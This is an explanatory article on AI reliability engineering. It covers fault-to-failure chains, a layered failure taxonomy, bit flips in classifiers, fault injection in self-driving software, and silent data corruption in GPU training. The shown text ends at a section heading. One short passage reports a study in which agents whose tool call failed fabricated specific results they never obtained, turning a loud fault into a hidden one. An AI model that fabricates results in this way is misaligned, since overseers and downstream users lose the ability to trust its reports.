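# How Reliability Failures Differ Across Conventional, Generative and Agentic AI Systems

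## Three kinds of AI system and how engineers describe failure

Reliability engineering is the study of how products fail, how often, and with what consequences. It began with machinery that wears out and later took in software, which fails because of mistakes in it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail in both ways, because their chips can overheat, their power supply can dip, and their operating systems have bugs. They also contain a trained model, which no programmer wrote line by line. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training program adjusted to fit a body of examples. A defective chip or a software bug may have quite different consequences in different AI systems, depending on what the model produces and what happens to that output.

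Suppose a railway's camera car photographs the track every night, and a model scores each image for how likely the rail is to be cracked. This crack detector is a conventional machine-learning system, meaning a trained model with a fixed kind of output, such as a class, a score or a control signal. A second model uses the images and scores to write an inspection report for the maintenance office. This report writer is a generative model, which produces open-ended content such as text, images or code, usually piece by piece. (For a language model, each piece is a token, which is a word or part of one.) A third system reads the report, orders a repair crew and closes the line. This repair agent is an agentic system, in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model acts on the signalling computer only through tool calls, which are structured requests to run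 a program, query a service or change something. The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs each request and returns the result.

These kinds of system overlap, and one can contain another. A generative model often does the reasoning inside an agent. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes how the model proposes actions and the surrounding components check, execute, limit and record them. The repair agent therefore probably contains a language model much like the report writer, and it may use the crack detector as a tool. An agent does not need language, though. A robotaxi is an agent even if passengers can't type to it, because it repeatedly perceives the street, steers and responds to the result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses five categories: predictive models, assistants whose user still makes the decision,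 systems tied to physical control, tool-using agents, and groups of agents. Separating the robotaxi from the software agent in this way is sensible because a deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, while a collision can't be undone.

### Reliability and the "required function"

The usual definition of reliability comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia. Its entry *reliability* (2015) defines the term as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. The interval can be expressed in hours, operating cycles, distance run or another stated unit. The conditions include stress, environment and maintenance. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same wording for AI. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, quote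 an older version that refers to "required functions", stated conditions and a specified period. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, point out that the meaning of the required function changes most from one kind of AI system to the next.

A railway could state the full requirements for the crack detector on one page. A hypothetical specification would require it to flag every crack longer than five millimetres and no more than one in a thousand images of sound rail, at speeds up to 80 kilometres an hour in dry weather, for 12 months between calibrations. Anyone with a set of rails that inspectors have already examined can check whether the detector meets the specification.

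This approach is harder to apply to the report writer. Lin and Zhang describe its function as producing trustworthy, factual, safe and contextually appropriate output, and someone has to judge whether a report meets each of those criteria. Two good inspectors would write different reports on the same rail, so there is no single correct text to compare with. Yet a report that describes the crack perfectly is worthless if it gives the wrong kilometre post. Pan and colleagues would also include the reasoning in the required function. On their account, a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning is still a failure, while a system that lacks evidence and refers the case to a person has succeeded. Invalid reasoning matters even when the report sends the crew to the right place, because a report that was right by luck gives no reason to trust the next one.

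The specification for the repair agent has to cover the agent's conduct as well as its results. Closing the line is correct if the rail is cracked, but an expensive mistake if the lens was smudged. The agent should also order a crew only once. Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to include unauthorised actions, policy violations, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, even when the agent reaches its goal. Such a list consists largely of things the agent should not do, and nobody can write down all of them.

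In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make part of the problem measurable. They divide reliability into consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when run again), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad its failures are). Their measure of consistent outcomes differs sharply from ordinary accuracy. If *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in 90% scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1 because its outcomes are fully consistent, which is useful to an operator, who can plan around a task the agent never completes. They deliberately leave safety out of their overall average, because averaging would hide the risk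 from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. Across 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Standards bodies have not settled the matter either. The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, which the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", without specifying a time period or conditions. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* describes a statistical assessment method that is still a working draft. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure first among their challenges. For conventional systems, engineers can at least use established standards for safety-critical equipment, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

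*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification. A system can meet its specification exactly and still fail because the specification was wrong. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one. These failures are rare for a crack detector but seem routine for a report writer or a repair agent.

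### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, such as a defective circuit or a bug. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is a departure from correct service that a user experiences.

Suppose the crack detector gives a cracked rail a score of 69 out of 100, and any score above 50 raises a flag. In binary, 69 is 1000101. A stray particle strikes the memory chip and changes the leading 1 to a 0, so the memory now holds 0000101, which is 5. Engineers call this change a bit flip, and Lin and Zhang list cosmic radiation and electromagnetic interference among its causes. The strike is the fault, the stored 5 is the error, and the missing flag is the failure. If the particle had hit the last digit instead, the score would have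 become 68 and the detector would still have flagged the rail. Many errors cause no failure. The program may overwrite the bad value before using it, or never use it at all, or a spare component may outvote it.

Error-correcting code (ECC) is a deliberate defence of this sort. ECC memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. Each extra bit records whether the number of 1s in a particular selection of the data bits is odd or even, and the selections overlap. When the computer reads the data back, the memory controller repeats the count. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies which one, and the controller flips it back, so the 5 becomes 69 again before the detector's program uses it. A common design corrects one flipped bit in a word of memory and detects two but cannot correct them, while three or more can go undetected.

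Error-correcting code (ECC) memory protects data only from errors that occur after the data is stored. If a defective processor calculates 5 instead of 69, the memory stores the 5 with valid check bits, and later reads return it without reporting an error. *Robust AI*, a chapter of the MLSysBook textbook, calls this silent data corruption, the standard term for wrong data that triggers no detection mechanism.

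The chain from fault to failure also repeats across components, because in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, one component's failure is a fault for whatever relies on it. When the crack detector fails to flag a crack, the report writer receives bad input and reports that the inspection found no defects. The repair agent reads the report and leaves the line open. Both the report writer and the agent handled the input they received correctly.

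Sometimes it is hard to find a faulty part. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. No component appears to have failed on its own, but the technician makes the wrong repair. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Identifying a fault therefore requires judgment, and the manager of the document store and the designer of the assistant may well disagree about the cause.

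### Loud and quiet failures

If the crack detector's program crashes halfway along the line, the morning shift finds half a file and sends the camera car out again. This is a loud failure, one that shows up as a crash, an error message or a timeout. If the detector keeps running but scores a cracked rail at 5, the failure is quiet, because the system returns a wrong result that looks valid. Avižienis and colleagues call these signalled and unsignalled failures. They note that the mechanism that checks the service and produces the signal can also fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service.

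Engineers use "silent failure" in two nearly opposite senses. For Avižienis and colleagues, a system fails silently when it delivers nothing at all, which somebody usually notices fairly soon. Machine-learning engineers mean that the system carries on but gives wrong answers. MLSysBook contrasts machine-learning systems, which often fail silently in this second sense, with traditional software, which often fails loudly. This is plausible as a tendency, since a program that takes a date as input will usually reject a string of garbage, whereas a neural network will process whatever numbers it receives and output more numbers. But conventional software can also give wrong answers without any warning, as a spreadsheet with a wrong formula does.

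Whether a failure is loud also depends on who observes it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) applies the terms to faults in the tools an agent uses. A fault is loud if the agent gets an error message, as when a tool times out, has disappeared or rejects a renamed parameter. A fault is quiet if the call succeeds and returns a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent. If the repair agent asks the depot how many crews are free, a timeout is a loud fault and a wrong count is a quiet one.

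But the maintenance office sees only what the agent reports, not the depot's reply. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that receive a failed tool call and then assert a specific result they never obtained. It argues that people or programs further down the line can recover from an honest "the data is unavailable", but not from a fabricated answer. An obvious fault in a tool can therefore become a hidden failure of the agent. The crack detector can't make up a result to hide a broken camera in this way, though a careless programmer could cause a similar problem by substituting a score of zero whenever an image is missing.

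### The 11-layer failure stack

In a chapter released as a preprint in October 2025, Lin and Zhang arrange the places where an AI system can go wrong in a stack of 11 layers. The foundations at the bottom are hardware, power, system software and AI frameworks (the program libraries developers use to build and run models). Above these are models and data, then four operational layers (applications, execution, monitoring and learning), and finally the agent layer, which handles planning and coordination. They stress that every layer can fail in every kind of system, and they compare the systems by scoring the "relative prominence" of each layer from 1 to 5. The table below condenses their comparison, with scores in brackets.

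| Layer | Failures common to all | Conventional | Generative | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Wear, overheating | Embedded computers (3) | Computing capacity for training and use (3) | Energy-hungry machines in the field (3) |
| 2. Power | Unstable voltage, depletion | Battery drain in robots (3) | Energy use and cost (3) | Load of whole fleets on the grid (4) |
| 3. System software | Crashes, driver conflicts | Bugs in controllers (3) | Fragile dependencies (3) | Operating systems for many agents (4) |
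| 4. AI frameworks | Instability, version conflicts | Mismatched pipelines (3) | Links between models and other software (4) | Libraries that coordinate agents (4) |
| 5. Models | Poor generalisation, inputs built to deceive | Brittleness within a task (4) | Plausible falsehoods, weak control (5) | Reasoning errors, unplanned strategies (5) |
| 6. Data | Drift, noise, wrong labels | Pipeline integrity (4) | Bias in web-scale or synthetic data (5) | Data that the agent selects itself (5) |
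| 7. Applications | Poor integration | Disrupted workflows (4) | Writing and design assistants (4) | Autonomous workflows (5) |
| 8. Execution | Delay, overload | Basic scheduling (3) | Scaling, real-time output (4) | Coordination of fleets (5) |
| 9. Monitoring | Unnoticed failure, too many alerts | Limited logging (2) | Checks for false or toxic content (4) | Oversight of goals (5) |
| 10. Learning | Bad retraining, drift | Offline retraining (2) | Flawed human feedback, fine-tuning (4) | Continual adaptation (5) |
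| 11. Agent | Conflicting goals, opaque reasoning | Absent or minimal (1) | Limited autonomy (2) | Full autonomy, coordination (5) |

The scores are Lin and Zhang's own judgement of where reliability work and discussion have concentrated. They are not failure rates, and the chapter gives no method for reproducing them. Some of the pattern follows almost directly from the definitions. A conventional system such as a crack detector has essentially no agent layer, so that layer scores 1 for conventional systems and 5 for agentic ones. Hardware scores 3 for all three kinds of system, which means it has received equal attention in each, but its failures could still have very unequal consequences. Seven of the 11 layers get the maximum score of 5 for agentic systems, so the scores do little to rank the layers for the kind of system that worries people most.

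Each layer has examples from transport, energy, healthcare, manufacturing and buildings. In one, a graphics processor with corrupted memory distorts MRI images without anyone noticing; in another, a surgical robot stalls when a driver program crashes. The examples illustrate what could happen, and none includes a date, place or measurement.

The chapter is perhaps more useful on how failures spread between layers. In Lin and Zhang's railway example, a failure spreads upwards when a badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train's wheel assembly causes false predictions of defects, which lead to needless rescheduling and delays. Failures can also spread downwards, as when automated agents trading in an electricity market place bids that strain the physical grid, or form a loop, as when a model retrains on its own mistakes. Xing and Lin expect upward spread to be more likely, since the upper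 layers cannot work without the lower ones. That is a reasonable inference from how the systems are structured, but it is not based on a count of incidents.

Lin and Zhang also asked practitioners which reliability issues they consider across the stack. At keynote talks, they gave audiences of engineers, managers and researchers a list of 47 issues and asked which ones they had considered in their work. They chart the results from two 2025 conferences, a maintenance conference in Rovinj, Croatia, in May and a transport conference in Lisbon in June. At both, most participants recognised fewer than 20 of the issues, and very few recognised more than 30. People knew about overfitted models, noisy data and application outages, but far fewer had thought about power stability or execution delays.

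A keynote audience does not represent any defined population, and the chapter's text does not give the number of respondents. All 47 issues on the list come from conventional AI, with none for the agent layer. The surveys therefore give little support to Lin and Zhang's remark that practitioners rarely acknowledge the risks of coordination among agents. They tentatively suggest that people who look after trains and track think more about the model than about the electricity.

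The comparison table has a similar gap. Its hardware row pairs embedded computers with conventional systems and training capacity with generative ones, so it shows what engineers focus on in each case but not whether the same fault would cause different failures. A flipped bit that hides a crack from the detector might also put a fluent false sentence in the report and send the repair agent to close the wrong line. Or it might do much the same damage in each system, and engineers may simply have been looking at different layers.

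## Bit flips in an image classifier

An image classifier is probably the easiest AI system in which to measure the damage from a flipped bit. Test photographs come with known labels, and an undisturbed network always gives the same photograph the same label. A tester can run the network normally, run it again with one bit changed, and compare the two labels. Repeating this thousands of times gives a failure rate. Most flips don't change the label, largely because of how computers store numbers.

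### One flip in the number 0.5

Neural networks often use 32-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction. The value of a typical number is

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 has a sign and fraction of 0 and a stored exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary), which represents 2⁻¹. If the first exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 254 and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the last fraction bit flips, the number grows by 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

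| Bit that flips | Direction | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 to 1 | about 0.50000006 |

Of the 32 bits that store 0.5, only the highest exponent bit can make the number enormous when flipped. The exponent bits just below it are already 1, so flipping any one of them moves the number towards zero, by less than 0.5.

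Suppose a simplified version of the railway's crack detector labels each photograph "cracked" or "sound", and one of its weights is 0.5. A bit flips in the copy of that weight that the chip has fetched for a single multiplication. The layer multiplies the weight by an input of 0.8 and adds other products that total 0.2, so the correct sum is 0.6. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the sum by about 5 × 10⁻⁸, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.4 × 10³⁸.

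The sum then goes through a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both wrong sums are positive, so they pass through. If the weight had been −0.5, the exponent flip would have produced a huge negative sum, which the rectifier would have replaced with an ordinary zero.

Next, a pooling step keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. If the 0.6 with its tiny error has neighbours of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, pooling keeps the 0.9 and discards the 0.6, so that flip has no further effect. The value of 1.4 × 10³⁸ exceeds all its neighbours, so pooling keeps it and discards the three correct values.

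The last layer multiplies the remaining values by further weights to give each label a score, and the detector picks the label with the higher score. Suppose the correct scores are 2.1 for "cracked" and 0.8 for "sound". An error of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would change the label only if the two scores were almost tied. The huge value, however, far outweighs all the others. If its weight is 0.3 in the "sound" score and −0.2 in the "cracked" score, "sound" scores about 4 × 10³⁷ and the detector misses the crack. If those two weights were swapped, the detector would still output "cracked", but the same error would also make it label a good rail "cracked".

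### How many flips change the label

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues simulated such faults in accelerators, chips built for neural-network arithmetic. They used three classifiers with 1,000 possible labels (AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN) and a small one, ConvNet, with ten. In each run they flipped one random bit in a latch, a circuit that briefly holds a value during a calculation. They did this 3,000 times per latch and tried six number formats. Their main measure of failure was a change in the top label from the fault-free run, so a flip that corrected a mistake also counted as a failure.

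In AlexNet with 32-bit floating point, 0.38% of the flips changed the label. Only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change it, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. In a 16-bit version of AlexNet, rectifiers and pooling removed about 84% of the errors before they reached the last layer. AlexNet and CaffeNet also have normalisation layers, which adjust each value according to its neighbours and so shrink values that are far too large.

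The number format mattered more than which of the three large networks was used. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit formats with the binary point in a fixed position, one for numbers up to about two million and the other for numbers up to 32. Flips changed AlexNet's label 7.19% of the time in the wide format and about 240 times less often in the narrow one, because the narrow format put a much lower limit on how large a corrupted value could become.

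Not all classifiers tolerate faults this well. Li and colleagues simulated an accelerator design called Eyeriss and flipped bits in its buffers, small memories that hold data for repeated use. A flip in the main buffer changed the label 69.7% of the time in the classifier ConvNet, but 0.16% of the time in AlexNet. The researchers attribute ConvNet's weakness to its few layers and its lack of normalisation. A small crack detector might behave more like ConvNet, and the railway would have to test it to find out.

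Two years later, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) reported in *Terminal Brain Damage* that in 18 of 19 image classifiers, between about 40% and 51% of the parameters (mostly weights) were vulnerable to a single bit flip. This seems to contradict AlexNet's 0.38%. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits would cut accuracy by more than a tenth, for example from 80% to below 72%. They looked for the worst bit in each parameter because they were concerned with deliberate attacks on memory.

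The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues counted parameters, whereas Li and colleagues counted flips. A vulnerable parameter may have only one dangerous bit out of 32. In VGG16, a large classifier, 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable. Hong and colleagues divided that share by 32 to estimate that a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of doing this much damage. The estimate is a lower bound because they tested every bit of every parameter only in their eight smallest models and flipped only the highest exponent bit in the largest ones.

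Damage from a flip in a stored weight also lasts longer, affecting every photograph until someone reloads the model, whereas a flip in a latch spoils one calculation.

Hong and colleagues' results support the explanation based on the number 0.5. In the five models where they compared flip directions, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1. When they replaced the rectifier in a small digit recogniser with a variant that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50% to 99%. In another digit recogniser, they converted the parameters to 8-bit integers, in which the highest bit is worth only 128. No parameter was then vulnerable, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

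Newer measurements have not changed this picture much. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective on their own study, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) list their original estimates alongside those of later studies. The numerical estimates of the chance that a fault reaches the output range from about 0.09% to 1.6%. The studies used different faults and number formats, so the list can't be used to rank the networks.

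### From a wrong label to an accident

A wrong label may do no harm in a car, because the camera takes another picture a fraction of a second later. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested complete driving systems in a simulator with DriveFI, a tool that injects faults while the software drives. They first injected 2,400 random faults, one per run, into the graphics processor running NVIDIA's driving software on three motorway routes. In 1.9% of the runs, the fault corrupted a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, but none of these runs became dangerous. In another 7.35%, the software crashed or froze, which Jha and colleagues expect a car's backup systems to handle.

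The software recovered partly because it received new sensor data 7.5 times a second. It also combined data from several sensors, tracked objects from one frame to the next and smoothed its commands. Even so, some objects kept the wrong label for up to eight frames, or about a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels some 36 metres.

By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero dangerous runs in 2,400 is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 800, and the result applies only to these three routes. So Jha and colleagues also searched for the worst cases, this time with Baidu's Apollo software on three city routes. They defined 41 kinds of corruption, such as full throttle or a pedestrian who disappears from the software's map of its surroundings. Each could occur at any of 2,400 moments on a route, and simulating all 98,400 combinations for a single route would have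 taken 615 days.

The researchers used a statistical model to narrow the search. It predicted the car's stopping distance under each candidate fault and selected the 561 faults for which that distance would exceed the clear road ahead. In simulation, 460 of these produced a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. All 460 fell within 68 of the 7,200 moments on the three routes. Typical examples were when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. The model found no critical moments on the route where no vehicle was directly ahead or behind.

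Jha and colleagues set whole variables to extreme values at the worst possible time, and used different software from the software that received the random processor faults. The 82% hazard rate among their selected faults therefore does not measure the chance that a bit flip causes a collision. It is better evidence about timing, since a corruption that is harmless on an open road can be dangerous as a pedestrian steps out.

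Failures are harder to count in a driving system than in a classifier. A classifier needs one fault-free run as its reference, but Jha and colleagues ran 50 fault-free drives per route and compared the spread of distances. The crack detector has less opportunity than a car to correct itself. Its next photograph probably shows a different piece of rail, so it can't catch a missed crack until the following night's run.

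### Faults that last until a reload

Later frames can correct an error only if the fault has gone away. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) found faults that persisted. They tested a commercial accelerator on a USB stick, with the finished chip in its package. Such a test can disturb the control circuits, which Li and colleagues left out of their simulations. A small coil above the chip delivered a brief magnetic pulse either before or while the chip classified 512 photographs. They ran 256 trials for each combination of three classifiers and two pulse timings, 1,536 in all.

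Of all the trials, 736 left accuracy essentially unchanged and 109 shifted it moderately. Another 313 ended in a hang or an error that required the researchers to cut the power and restart the stick. In the remaining 378, accuracy fell from its normal 71–78% to below 5% and stayed there until they reloaded the model, but the stick still reported each classification as successful. This failure occurred in 18–31% of trials, depending on the classifier and the timing. It also happened when the pulse struck an idle chip with the model already loaded, so checking the model at loading time would not have caught it.

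Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full output for 22 of the collapses. In 12 of them, every photograph received the same label and some scores were at the limits of the number format, similar to the effect one huge value would have in the crack detector. In the other ten, the scores looked ordinary, but the labels were concentrated in fewer classes. The researchers could not tell whether the pulse had damaged the weights, the chip's instructions or its settings, so a flipped weight is only one possible cause.

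These percentages are weak evidence about failures in normal use, because Kučerák and colleagues aimed at a spot they already knew to be sensitive, tested a single stick, and ran no equally long series without pulses for comparison. When they pulsed an idle chip at 2,750 random positions, only three trials produced a clear collapse. The experiment does show that a packaged accelerator can keep returning wrong labels indefinitely without reporting an error.

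### Range checks and duplicated computation

Once a classifier is trained and fixed, its internal values are predictable, so checking them for errors takes little computation. In fault-free runs, AlexNet's last layer produced numbers between about −6 and 16, so a value of 10³⁸ is clearly abnormal. Li and colleagues recorded the normal range of each layer, added a 10% margin and raised an alarm for anything outside it. In a trial with 180,000 injected faults, the check caught 92.5% of those that changed the label. False alarms on harmless faults amounted to about 10% of all injected faults.

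The detector can also cap an excessive value and continue. Li and colleagues say that Ranger, their later tool for doing this, made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient with no loss of accuracy. But when Hong and colleagues capped every rectifier in AlexNet at 6, accuracy dropped from 56.5% to 39.8%, although the share of vulnerable parameters also fell, from 47% to 3%. Separate caps based on each layer's normal maximum preserved accuracy and left about 5% of the parameters vulnerable.

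Range checks cannot catch a wrong value of ordinary size. For this reason, Li and colleagues left ConvNet and the narrow number formats out of their trial. A check on the final scores would also have missed the ten USB-stick collapses that produced ordinary-looking output.

Duplicated computation covers more of these cases. The system runs the same network twice and compares the answers, or runs it three times and takes a majority vote, which doubles or triples the computation. Comparing only the final labels ignores the many errors that rectifiers and pooling remove, which a comparison of every intermediate bit would flag. Chip designers can also strengthen only the latches that hold the most sensitive bits. Li and colleagues estimate that this could cut latch failures a hundredfold with 20–25% more latch area.

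Running the network twice on the same chip would not help if the chip held a corrupted model, because both runs could give the same wrong answer. Kučerák and colleagues therefore suggest using separate accelerators for the two runs. For severe collapses, they propose a cheaper method: classify a few reference photographs at regular intervals and reload the model if an answer changes. The railway could do this with pictures of rails that inspectors have already examined. After a failed check, it would also have to rescore every photograph taken since the last successful check.

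## Defective processors in the training of language models

A railway that doubts its crack detector can reload the model and score the photographs again, but a company still training the language model for a report writer has no finished model to reload. The training can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. In 2024 Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), records 466 interruptions in 54 days of that training. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected.

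An unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average over the 54 days (1,296 hours). The GPUs ran for a combined 21.2 million hours, or about 50,700 hours per unexpected interruption. At that rate, a single GPU would run for about 5.8 years between interruptions, so the individual GPUs were not especially unreliable.

Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, or one every four hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory another 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Other publications often quote a shorter interval of 2.78 hours, which *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives as the time between hardware failures. That figure comes from dividing the length of the training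 run by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and software bugs.

At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. This is a rough estimate, because failure rates vary between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about six times as many failures per GPU-hour as in the Llama 3 run.

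### Why one GPU stops the others

In each training step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text. This forward pass ends with the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. In the backward pass, the program computes the gradient, which has one number for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight changed. An optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

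To save time, the program keeps many identical copies of the model and gives each a different part of the batch. (A model as large as Llama 3 does not fit on one GPU, so a group of GPUs holds each copy.) The copies average their gradients, and all apply the same average. No copy can start the next step until the average arrives, so if one GPU stops, the other 16,383 soon have to wait.

Operators prepare for crashes by saving checkpoints, which contain the weights and the optimizer's working data. After a crash, they replace the broken machine, load the latest checkpoint on every GPU and repeat the steps since then. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a crash would waste 15 minutes of work on average. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions, repeating that work alone would take up 8% of the time. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so the average interruption, planned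 or not, must have taken up less than 17 minutes. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

Smaller training runs also keep spare machines ready. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spares for a run on 480 GPUs, which had hardware problems almost every week. ByteRobust, the system Wan and colleagues describe, keeps tested machines on standby and can save a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9% extra time. It kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time.

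Training failures are easier to diagnose when they produce a clear sign. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months of training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. About 72% came with an error message or another clear sign, and engineers usually noticed these within about a minute and located the cause in 2 to 15 minutes. Another 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. The remaining 11% gave no clear sign of their cause, and most of those were hangs, in which the job stopped making progress. A hung job writes nothing to its log until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes expires.

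A GPU can also produce correct results too slowly. Because of the averaging step, one such GPU, called a straggler, can slow down thousands of healthy ones. Meta's engineers found stragglers hard to detect because they looked like slow but working communication, and built tools to rank the most suspicious connections. *TrainMover* cites measurements in which background programs and network anomalies slowed training by about 35% on average. Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs adjusted their clocks in the midday heat.

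### From a wrong product to every copy of the model

A GPU that runs at full speed but multiplies incorrectly is more dangerous than a straggler, which slows training but leaves the model intact. Suppose four copies of a model, each on its own GPU, calculate the gradient for one weight and should get 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, which average 0.02. A defective circuit in the fourth GPU returns a wrong product, so its gradient comes out as 400. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch the error because the value was already wrong when it was stored. The average is now about 100, and all four copies change the weight by the same wrong amount.

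The copies are still identical after the update, so comparing their weights would not reveal the error. The next checkpoint will also contain the wrong weight. The effect depends heavily on the size of the error. If the fourth gradient had come out as 0.024, the average would have been 0.021, and with 1,000 copies instead of four, the error would have barely changed the average.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days on average. Google reported such events "every week or two" in its own training, according to the reference page *Silent data corruption*. Both companies could count only the cases they recognised.

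### AEGIS: checking the arithmetic as it happens

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe AEGIS, a system that checks calculations on ByteDance's GPUs while training continues. One of its checks uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the work. To check the product of two matrices A and B, AEGIS adds up each row of the product. It then adds up each row of B and multiplies A by those totals. The two results should agree:

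(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the first row of the product is (19, 22), with a sum of 41. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a defective circuit turned the 22 into 26, the sums would be 45 and 41. The second calculation is much cheaper than a full multiplication.

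Rounding complicates this check because most training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the two sums differ slightly even on a chip without defects. GPUs add up the products in 32 bits before rounding them to 16, and AEGIS takes its sums before that rounding. Lei and colleagues tested sums taken before and after rounding, using artificial errors about as large as the usual 32-bit rounding difference. The sums taken before rounding revealed 98% of the errors, and those taken after revealed none.

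AEGIS also checks calculations that the training program already does twice. To save memory, programs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. The two versions should match in every bit, so AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of each and compares them. If a row sum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the calculation, mostly while the GPU is waiting for other GPUs, and reports an error only if the repeat confirms it.

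In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, such as a "not a number" (NaN) loss. A count based on visible failures, such as Meta's six, may therefore miss most of the corruption. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs.

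AEGIS slowed these jobs by just 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications. Checking all of them slowed smaller test jobs by up to 2.6%.

Lei and colleagues tested AEGIS by running a training task ten times on each of eight machines with known silent faults. AEGIS detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two. ByteDance had earlier put the detection rate of such tests at about 70%. Lei and colleagues think the rate was lower here because all eight machines had already passed a strict stress test, which left only hard cases. They know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed in production, where the error was in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check, and they can't rule out others.

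Every incident recurred on the GPU where it first occurred, which suggests lasting hardware defects. Random particle strikes, which many bit-flip simulations assume, are therefore a poor model of these faults. The defects were still intermittent. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU made errors in a single matrix unit, while other circuits in the same part of the chip handled the same numbers correctly. A third had a single flipped bit in memory, which error-correcting code should repair, but the GPU neither corrected the error nor issued a warning.

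### SDCHunter: replaying the training that went wrong

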